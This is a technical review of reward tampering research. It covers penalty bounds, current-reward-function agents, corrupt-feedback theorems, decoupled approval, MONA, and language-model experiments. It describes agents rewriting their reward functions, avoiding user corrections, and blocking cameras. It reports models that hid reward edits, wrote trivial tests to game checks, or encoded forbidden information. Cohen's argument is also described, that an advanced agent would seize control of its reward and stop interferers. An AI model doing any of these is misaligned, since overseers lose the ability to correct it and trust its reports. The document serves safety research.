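Everitt and Hutter point out that a reward function can't "punish" an agent for tampering once the agent has replaced it. Suppose the designers of the warehouse program add a rule that subtracts 100 at every step after the agent has edited the program. If the agent replaces the whole program with one that always returns 1, it receives 1 at the next step, whether the penalty was 100 or 1,000.

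*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports an experiment on input tampering. Metoyer trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs, loosely modelled on drives such as hunger. An extra action set all three needs to zero at once, which changed the reward function's inputs but not the function itself. With no penalty for this action, the agents learned the task in 1 of 20 training runs. A penalty of 0.01 per use raised this to 3 runs, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. But the training code subtracted the penalty every time, and the agents could not alter that code. If the action had also deleted the penalty, an agent would have incurred it at most once.

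### How large a penalty would have to be

Designers could instead charge the agent just before the replacement takes effect. An invented example, not one from the literature, shows how much they would have to charge. Let *r* be the reward per step for honest work, *M* the maximum reward per step after the replacement, and γ the discount factor. An agent that replaces the function now gains M − r at every later step, which is worth

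γ(M − r) + γ²(M − r) + … = γ/(1 − γ) · (M − r).

The penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds this sum. With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and r = 0.5, the sum is 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. A reward function that always returns something between 0 and 1 can't come close, because the most it can withhold at the present step is the 0.5 that honest work would have earned. The designers would have to subtract as much as the agent earns in 99 honest steps. The more the agent cares about the future, the larger the penalty has to be:

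| Discount factor γ | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 |

In a simulator, designers can set the penalty to 50 or any other number. But the agent may be able to choose *M*. If the new program returns a million at every step, the penalty has to exceed about 99 million. The designers could limit the numbers that the channel to the agent can carry, but then they would be relying on the channel as well as the reward function.

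*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the same series in an impossibility proof about corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi imagines an action that fixes all subsequent rewards at a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Its discounted total is that constant divided by 1 − γ, which is more than any plan can earn from genuine rewards. Nayebi concludes that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment with such an action, an off switch and certain catastrophic states. However, the proof counts the inflated reward from the step on which the agent acts. It therefore assumes that the original function applies no penalty before the replacement takes effect, so it doesn't rule out preventing the replacement with a large enough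 penalty at that point.

### Covering every route

The penalty also has to apply however the agent reaches the machinery. In the invented example, if a detector catches only half of all attempts, the penalty must exceed 99. If the detector always misses one route, no penalty will deter an agent that knows about it. A large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest actions, a penalty of 99 reduces the agent's reward by an average of 0.99 per honest action, about twice what an honest step earns, and the agent may avoid useful work that looks suspicious.

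Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how penalising one way of avoiding shutdown can push an agent towards another. In the example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. It can refuse requests or press a button that disables them. If the designers penalise refusals, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If they reward acceptance instead, it loops back to trigger extra requests. They could penalise both refusing and pressing the button, but in a larger environment there may be too many ways to avoid shutdown to list, and the agent may notice some that they missed.

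A penalty for every self-modification would be too broad. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that some self-modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code faster but leaves its behaviour essentially the same. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only useful changes.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* avoids the list by restricting the agent's actions. The agent estimates the reward it will observe in a state and, separately, the reward that the user's true utility function would give there. It may take an action only if the two estimates agree. Suppose a chess agent doesn't yet know which positions are wins and thinks rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely. If it jammed its reward sensor at 1, it would be almost certain to observe a 1, but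 it would still think there was only a one-in-three chance that the true reward was 1. The estimates disagree, so the agent may not jam the sensor, even though the designers never described the sensor or the ways to jam it. The designers must still make the two estimates agree whenever the agent has not tampered, and the paper leaves open how to do that robustly.

Hudson's own solution corresponds to the first row of the table, where γ is 0 and later rewards don't count. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change to the reward function comes too late to affect that reward. Such an agent would normally ignore the long-run effects of its actions, so Hudson sets the reward equal to a prediction of the action's long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent would refuse all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting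 them.

Hudson proves that an optimal agent of this kind has no incentive to tamper with its goal, even if training has led it to value the reward itself. He also proves that, if the agent has a wide enough choice of actions, only goals that do not depend on an action's actual consequences have this robust protection. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a reward function that prevents its own replacement. But the designers now need an accurate prediction of the consequences, even though the actual consequences never affect the reward. They have also had to change when the agent receives the reward and how far ahead it looks.

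### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter leave the reward function as it is and change the sum that the agent maximises. At time *k*, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t),

where *t* runs over the remaining steps, S_t is the state of the stones and Θ_t is whatever reward settings will apply at that time. A current-reward-function agent maximises

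Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k).

The agent scores every future state with the current settings, Θ_k. It cannot benefit from changing Θ_k, because Θ_k was fixed before it chose its action.

When the grid's settings start out right, a standard agent flips the rock setting to earn 3 per step. A current-reward-function agent scores the same plan with the current settings and gets −1, so it delivers only the diamond, which scores 1. This agent must be able to predict future states and to apply the reward function to states it has only imagined. Everitt and colleagues call the second ability "query access" to the reward function.

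Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Hibbard later proved that an agent that judges changes by its current utility function will not modify that function, provided it makes a change only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped this condition and proved that if an agent takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges them by its current utility function, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications.

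A chess program that finds a bug in its text interface illustrates the result. By typing a command instead of a move, the program can change its utility function to one that always returns 1. If it scores each future with the utility function it will have at that point, it sends the command. If it scores them with its current utility function, it predicts that after the change it would no longer try to win and would play worse, so it makes a chess move instead.

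### Two versions of the agent

A current-reward-function agent may pursue different aims at different times. For example, an agent that has been carrying rocks to the goal area may start carrying them out again if the user corrects its settings. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that account for such changes when planning from agents that ignore them.

The difference matters most in the version of the grid where the settings start out wrong. Diamonds are worth −1 and rocks are worth 1, and the user corrects these values if the agent visits. The grid has one diamond and two rocks.

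An agent that anticipates changes to its aim uses its present settings to score what its later self would do in each case. If it visits the user, its later self will deliver the diamond and keep the rocks out, which scores −1 per step. If it walks around the user, its later self will deliver both rocks, which scores 2. If it sets both parameters to 1, as a standard agent does, its later self will deliver all three stones, which scores 1. The agent therefore avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks.

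If an agent ignores the fact that its aim will change, it plans as if it will always want rocks. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. Its direct route to the rocks goes past the user, who corrects the settings. The agent then judges the future by the new settings and delivers the diamond.

| Initial settings | Agent that anticipates its change of aim | Agent that ignores it |
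|---|---|---|
| Right | Protects the settings and delivers the diamond | Has no reason to change the settings and delivers the diamond |
| Wrong | Avoids the user and delivers rocks | Accepts the correction and delivers the diamond |

Avoiding the user counts as function tampering, so this change to the sum doesn't always prevent tampering. In the bottom-left case, better specification would have helped, because an agent whose settings were right from the start would have had no error to protect. But the designers would have had to get everything right before the agent started, and user corrections were supposed to make that unnecessary. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe similar problems with agents that anticipate their own changes. An agent meant to keep learning its utility function may want to stop, and one meant to explore may turn itself into one that doesn't.

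The agent that ignores its change of aim accepts correction but doesn't look for it. If the user were in a far corner of the grid, it would collect rocks indefinitely. It also has no reason to protect good settings, and might step on one on its shortest route. Everitt and Hutter say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

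Developers may make this choice without realising it. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses of two standard learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns an action's value from what the agent actually does next, and some variants may naturally account for changes of aim. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next, and may naturally ignore such changes.

### Three assumptions

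Everitt and Hutter's results depend on assumptions about how the reward function is connected to everything else.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it does not directly affect the world. This fails if other people or programs can read it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate, even though it judges the deal by its current function.

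The second assumption is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. If a user always responds to a faulty setting by unlocking a cupboard and fetching a manual, an agent might change the setting to find out what is in the cupboard. This assumption matters only for agents that anticipate changes to their aims, because other agents plan as if they will never see the later settings.

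The third is that the reward depends on the state of the task and not on the later reward settings. This rules out the most natural penalty for tampering. Suppose the designers add a rule to the current function that subtracts 10 at every step when the settings differ from today's. Even an agent that ignores its change of aim would then have a reason to avoid the user, because a correction would trigger the penalty. The designers would need a rule that distinguishes the user's changes from the agent's, including changes the agent tricked the user into making.

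### Learning the intended reward function

Everitt and Hutter also consider agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it doesn't know and can't change. It uses what the user says or does as evidence about that function. In the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user's corrections are reliable. It gains nothing by faking a correction, because a fake wouldn't be evidence of what the user wants.

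The designers have to tell the agent how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from experience within the model. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Misspecification can therefore reappear in the rule for interpreting evidence. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) describes this rule explicitly, as a fixed process the agent uses to estimate the reward function from data.

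Under the counterfactual approach, the agent optimizes the reward function it would have had if it had followed some safe, fixed policy. In the grid, that policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. The robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks. They suggest rewarding it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. It then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But when a user changes their mind, the same method may make the agent ignore a real correction that the user would not have made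 under the safe policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a compensatory reward that makes an agent indifferent to a planned change of reward function. If the agent expects 50 under the old function and 20 under the new one, it receives an extra 30 at the changeover. The agent then has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also loses nothing by deleting the rule that grants this reward, so the arrangement is unstable. A small additional reward would give the agent a reason to keep the rule.

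### What counts as specification

The best reply for defenders of the remedy claim is that Everitt and Hutter describe the step from Θ_t to Θ_k as "a change to the utility function". The standard agent did what its objective required, which was to maximise whatever rewards arrived. Its designers wanted it to maximise reward as their own function would calculate it. Once they wrote a better objective, the agent lost its incentive to tamper, although it could still reach the settings. On this view, tampering was a specification error, but the error was in the objective and not in the reward function.

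A current-reward-function agent can control its settings but, under the three assumptions, gains nothing by tampering with them. This is a good reply to Africa and Ting's view that the solution is to deny agents control of their reward signals.

Yet the reward function *R* is identical in the two sums, so given the same settings, it assigns the same value to every arrangement of stones. A designer could remove the incentive by changing Θ_t to Θ_k without improving any of those values, and improving them alone would not have removed it. Better specification therefore solved the problem only if "specification" means the agent's whole objective rather than just the reward function.

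Researchers draw this boundary in different places. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, so making the agent short-sighted counts as changing its goal. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a failure to defer. This set of weighted scores is a specification, but not an improved version of the original reward.

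Even the broader meaning doesn't cover every case. The two versions of the current-reward-function agent have the same reward function and, in Everitt and Hutter's terms, the same utility function. They differ only in how they predict their own later behaviour. Yet in the grid with wrong initial settings, one delivers rocks and the other delivers the diamond.

A defender could also count the prediction rule as part of the specification, since Everitt and Hutter say an agent that ignores its change of aim optimises "a hypothetical objective". But "specification" would then include the reward function, the objective, the timing of rewards and how the agent plans. The remedy claim would mean only that a well-designed agent does not tamper, which nobody disputes. It would also no longer support the advice to concentrate on improving the reward, which made the claim interesting.

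### When the incentive is gone but the access remains

An agent with no reason to change its reward function may still change it by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. In the experiment where words on the floor specified the reward, Everitt and colleagues gave their agent one estimate of how many rocks it could deliver and another of how many diamonds, and the words determined which estimate it maximised. If the agent bumped into the reward word on its way to a diamond, it could start collecting rocks. A wall around the word would have prevented this, but a better objective would not have.

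Protecting the reward function also doesn't protect its inputs. The chess program that won't rewrite its utility function might still alter the chessboard software to report false wins. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this case. Everitt and Hutter propose combining the two repairs, so that the agent applies its current reward function to its beliefs about the world instead of to raw observations.

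The theorems also describe agents that already maximise the right sum, but developers have to produce such agents by training. Metoyer found that good incentives were not enough to make training succeed. The total reward from relieving needs could not exceed 0.75, and in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of finishing the task earned more. In the best plan he found, the agent used the reset action once or twice and then went on to the goal. The reward therefore gave the agents no reason to abandon the task. Yet across four training set-ups without a charge, agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, and their choices stayed close to random. Agents with the same reward but no reset action learned it in 71 of 80.

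## Whether the intended outcome can be learned from feedback the agent can influence

Protecting a reward function only makes sense if it is the right one. For many tasks, nobody can write the right one by hand, because it would have to recognise a clean house or a satisfied user in every world state. Developers instead let agents learn what people want from rewards, ratings or demonstrations. These signals pass through sensors and people that the agent's actions can affect. A defender of the remedy claim therefore has to explain how an agent could learn the right reward from feedback it may have corrupted.

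### Two worlds with the same rewards

In their model of corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues proved that without some assumption about the corruption, an agent cannot learn the intended outcome from feedback it can influence. If any intended reward function R* and any corruption function C are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which both the intended reward and the corruption are flipped:

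R⁻(s) = 1 − R*(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The two flips cancel, because C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(R*(s)). In each state, the agent observes the same reward in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

At each step, the intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a policy that collects G in the original world over t steps collects t − G in the mirror world. If M and m are the most and the least any policy could collect in the original world, then the most any policy could collect in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

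Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In another, it is 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. Over 100 steps, a robot that only showers has a regret of 80 in the first world and 0 in the second, while a robot that only bakes has a regret of 0 in the first and 80 in the second. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its time evenly, which gives a regret of 40 in each world.

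Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and intended reward. The theorem applies equally to the boat in the lagoon and to a hijacked reward channel, so it doesn't support either side of the dispute over whether tampering is a kind of misspecification. But it does show that an agent can't discover the intended reward just by collecting more of the same feedback.

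Some natural assumptions are too weak to ensure that an agent can learn the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the observed reward purely as evidence of it. Suppose the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. It explores every state and settles in the one that seems best. However, the same observed rewards can occur in another world where that state is the worst and some unpromising state is the best. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the agent's assumptions don't exclude it. If *n* states might be corrupt, the agent's average regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states.

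Giving an agent the right objective isn't enough. An agent that treats reward as evidence does not aim to inflate its reward, but it may still stay in the shower permanently because it cannot find out that the reward it observes there is corrupt. It can therefore do as badly as an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward.

### Checking one state from another

The robot learns about the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is wet. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable it is for a robot to stand in the shower.

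The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there. With decoupled feedback, the agent is told in both states that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If either report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the reports are true. An ordinary agent is told that A is worth 0 only in A, and that B is worth 1 only in B. It can rule out only the possibility that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, because both states would then have to be corrupt.

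More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can learn the intended reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe that state's reward from a state known to be safe;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

If q = 3, for example, seven observations are enough. At most three can be wrong, so at least four will agree on the correct reward and win a majority vote. Once the agent has learned the rewards, it can reduce its average regret to zero in the long run.

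Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could meet the first condition if the designers had made sure the feedback was sound. Stories could meet the second, since people can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere.

These conditions assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. A supervisor who mistakes glass for diamonds will make the same mistake in every room, so the mistake will win the majority vote. Decoupling helps when feedback is distorted on its way to the agent, but it can't correct feedback that was wrong from the start.

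Tampering also makes the second condition much harder to meet because, as with the quantiliser, at least half of all states are corrupt once the state includes the reward machinery. The agent would then need observations from more states than exist. That leaves only the first condition, which requires a place where the agent can trust the feedback because its own actions could not have corrupted that feedback.

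This result partly supports the remedy claim, because an agent that learned the correct rewards and maximised them would have no reason to seek out corrupt states. But the agent could learn them only because there was some feedback it could not influence.

### Can language models use a verified record?

Even if reliable feedback exists, the learner still has to use it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, September 2026) tests this with a simple text game. One of two options is worth 1 point and the other is worth nothing. A source reports the result of each round, accurately for the first four. After that, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

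A swap with an honest source produces the same reports as no swap with a lying source. This is a small version of the mirror worlds in the no-free-lunch theorem. Nik Khah then added one verified record, an independent statement of what a later round had paid. Under the rules, a source that starts lying never stops, so this record is enough to determine which case is true.

Three language models had to say whether the source was honest, answering with a single letter and without first reasoning in writing. The table shows how often they were right across 64 versions of the game in four wordings.

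| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, honest source | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Swap, honest source | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| No swap, lying source | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Swap, lying source | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models nearly always identified lying sources correctly, but they often labelled honest ones as liars. The clearest evidence is in the top row, where nothing had changed and the record agreed with the source. Qwen 72B still labelled the source a liar 38% of the time, although it was right every time when the prompt stated the answer. The second row is less reliable because Qwen 72B and Llama made mistakes there even when the prompt stated the answer. Nik Khah also discounts Llama's top-row score under a strict reading of the study's rules.

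Irrelevant details affected the verdicts on honest sources. The Qwen models did worse when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when "honest" had the later of the two answer letters.

The models also failed to act on their verdicts about whether the source was lying. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked them which of two new options was the winning one, with only the source's reports as evidence. If the source was lying, the right choice was the option it had reported as losing. In games where they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models made that choice at most 20% of the time, and Llama at most 44%.

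These were open models from 2024, and they had to answer without working through the problem, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do when they reason at length. The scores do show that a system can misjudge its feedback even when it has enough information to judge it correctly. An agent that falsely accused an honest source and reversed its reports would corrupt a reward that had been correct. Nik Khah did not observe any model doing this.

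### When the evidence is what people do

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent instead shares an environment with a person and infers the intended reward from the person's actions. Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this prevents reward corruption. Some argued that the agent would have no incentive to corrupt signals it used only as evidence. Others thought the agent would be as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

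Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which a robot cannot learn the intended outcome from feedback it can influence. The two states can be pictured as a kitchen and a shower. The robot can go to either one, or wait and let the person's action decide. Whenever it waits in the shower, it sees the person choose to stay, but half the time they both end up in the kitchen. The person may want to stay, with staying working only half the time. Or the person may be trying to reach the kitchen, which also works only half the time, while the robot's wet sensors misread the choice.

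Bayes' rule gives the odds that the sensors are misreading, given the robot's data:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | misreading) / P(data | no misreading).

Both explanations predict the same data, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds never change. If the robot starts 10% sure that its sensors are misreading, it will still be 10% sure after a million observations. It goes to the shower and stays there, which is the worst thing it could do if the person wanted the kitchen. Waiting in the kitchen wouldn't help, because the person's actions there have no effect on where the two of them go next.

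The robot therefore needs a model of its feedback that it cannot learn from its data. The designers have to specify how likely its sensors are to misread, and where. They could do this well or badly, but these are facts about the sensors, and even a perfect description of how good the kitchen and the shower are would not include them. Everitt and colleagues add that the example needs a much more elaborate set-up than the equivalent failure in ordinary reinforcement learning, so agents of this kind may be less vulnerable in practice.

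### The message and what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a very advanced agent would have reason to conclude, rather than merely suspect, that the reward signal itself was what mattered. When people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may decide that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can prove it wrong.

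Cohen explained the argument on Hear This Idea with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding up a different number on paper in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis.

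The argument has six assumptions. The right-hand column gives a case in which each would fail, drawn mostly from Cohen's own examples.

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of where its reward might come from | A narrow system that never has to work out its goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | A pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible |
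| It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any theory about computers |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | A short-sighted agent, for which any test takes up much of the time it cares about |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about reward before the door opens |
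| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people trying to stop it |

If all six assumptions hold, the agent runs the test and adopts the camera hypothesis. It then has a reason to secure permanent control over what the camera records and to stop anyone who might interfere.

Some invented numbers show how the cost of the test depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step and the paper would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis were true. The test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, the test raises its expected reward at each later step from 0.8 to 0.82. That is worth doing if the agent cares about more than 41 steps. If it gives the hypothesis a 0.1% chance, it has to care about more than 4,000. An agent that cares only about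 the next five steps wouldn't run the test in either case. (The calculation ignores the risk that someone sees the paper and switches the agent off.)

Critics such as Turner can accept that a capable agent would work out where its reward came from, but they deny that it would necessarily act on this knowledge. Turner's robot, for example, understands the reward button and leaves it alone. These critics dispute a premise behind the whole table, that the agent treats reward as evidence about its goal.

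One of the podcast's hosts questioned the assumption about bias, suggesting that the designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal for this, such as a button. The hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button would then fit all the data. He agreed that this makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and that enough such additions might lead an agent to dismiss it. He said he would like to see people study the idea.

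The other host pointed out that taking over the world is very hard. Cohen's argument concerns only very advanced agents, and he doubts it applies to weaker ones, which would expect people to shut them down. So the argument doesn't explain smaller cases such as o3 replacing its evaluator.

The box is a difficult case for the remedy claim because, by assumption, it already gives every world state the right value. Cohen notes that it would be awkward to say that anyone had misspecified the goal. A defender could reply that the designers really implemented the box together with the camera. That is misspecification in the wide sense, but the box could not display a better number.

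### Rating an action the agent did not take

Researchers have also changed how agents learn from feedback. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues introduced decoupled approval, which they tested in REALab, the simulated world where agents receive feedback through movable blocks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise approval one step at a time. The update is

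Δθ = α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s),

where *k* is the action that the agent asked about and d̃ is the approval that it received, including any corruption.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next piece of feedback. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| How the agent gets feedback | Average for working | Average for pressing |
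|---|---|---|
| It asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| It asks about an independently chosen action | 6 | 5 |
| As above, but the button only affects answers about pressing | 1 | 5 |

In the first row, training reinforces pressing the button. In the second, the agent still presses it half the time, but the extra points are spread evenly over questions about both actions. Working therefore still scores 1 point more than pressing the button, as it would with uncorrupted feedback. Uesato and colleagues prove that if corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, the average update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

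In REALab, standard algorithms led to tampering, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well. A version of decoupled approval based on Q-learning could still lead to tampering unless it corrected for the agent asking for feedback on some actions more often than others.

The supervisor doesn't have to know that tampering is possible. Each action deserves the same approval in the first row of the table as in the second, but the agent learns to tamper in one and to work in the other. This counts against the remedy claim, because the improvement comes from separating the action that might corrupt the feedback from the action the feedback is about.

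The third row shows the method's main limitation. A personal assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them, which would raise the user's approval of persuasion in particular. The proof doesn't cover this kind of corruption. It also assumes that the user understands the environment well enough to judge long-term consequences, and the experiments used an artificial approval signal that was accurate by design. Decoupled approval can protect the user's judgements from some kinds of corruption, but it still depends on those judgements being good in the first place.

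### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a related idea to prevent tampering that takes several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

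Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, so it has no reason to disable a sensor now to get more reward later. It does have an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the person rating it.

One experiment takes place on a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one block into the hole. It earns 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when the camera detects a block entering the hole. If the agent first parks a block in front of the camera, it can push both blocks in and earn a second point, which offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

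Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task properly. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one block, as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent completed the task less reliably. Even with large errors, though, the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough for good performance and too short for tampering.

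Here the designers prevented tampering by limiting how far ahead the agent looked, so they did not have to detect or penalise it. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the problem, much as the history-based reward function contains a copy of the solution. The experiment with errors makes this less of a concern, because the approval in it was only a rough guide.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model was in effect writing part of its own reward function. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA and the same rewards at each step, the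 model earned less reward but wrote better code.

Another experiment shows how easily this protection can disappear. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more or less favourably. Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on an actual result instead of the overseer's judgement. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten application and used its score as the approval. With this change, the model trained with MONA also began hinting at nationality.

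Basing approval on real results brought the problem back because the model could influence those results, though such approval would normally seem more accurate than a guess. Approval that ignores results avoids this, but it limits the agent to plans whose value people can see in advance. If the approval measures how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, a MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert, as measured by the reward it is trained on. It would probably not discover anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues suggested better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time, and proposed MONA for future systems whose tampering people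 might be unable to detect.

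## What language models show about gaming and tampering

Most of the experiments described so far took place in small simulated worlds, where researchers had built in a way to tamper. A language model working as a coding agent can often tamper even when nobody has set up a way to do so, because it can edit the tests that check its code and sometimes the logs that record what it did. If models that learn to game their reward go on to tamper with it, the two behaviours have a common source in training, even if they need different fixes. If clearer instructions stopped both, that would favour the misspecification view. Both sides would find it hard to explain a model that tampers when tampering brings it no reward.

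### From flattery to the reward function

In 2024, Anthropic trained a language model in a series of environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward. They never trained it in this setting, so anything it did there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

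The model altered its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it tried to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic reports that models trained on flattery went on to alter the checklist without being trained to, and that models trained to alter the checklist went on to alter the reward function. Altering the checklist is already input tampering by the definitions used here, because it changes how a signal relates to the world state. The models therefore moved from gaming to tampering before they were shown the reward function.

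This partly supports the misspecification view. The early environments rewarded the wrong behaviour, and without those mistakes the model didn't tamper. But correcting them afterwards, by training the model to stop flattering users, only made it tamper much less often, and still more than the model that had never learned to flatter. Adding standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

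Anthropic set up the experiment to make tampering more likely. The researchers rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan. They made no claim about how models in everyday use at the time would behave.

Later work suggests that this kind of transfer depends on the model. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight, though awareness of being tested may have contributed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than expected training models to cheat with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating from one coding problem to another, whereas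 OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily.

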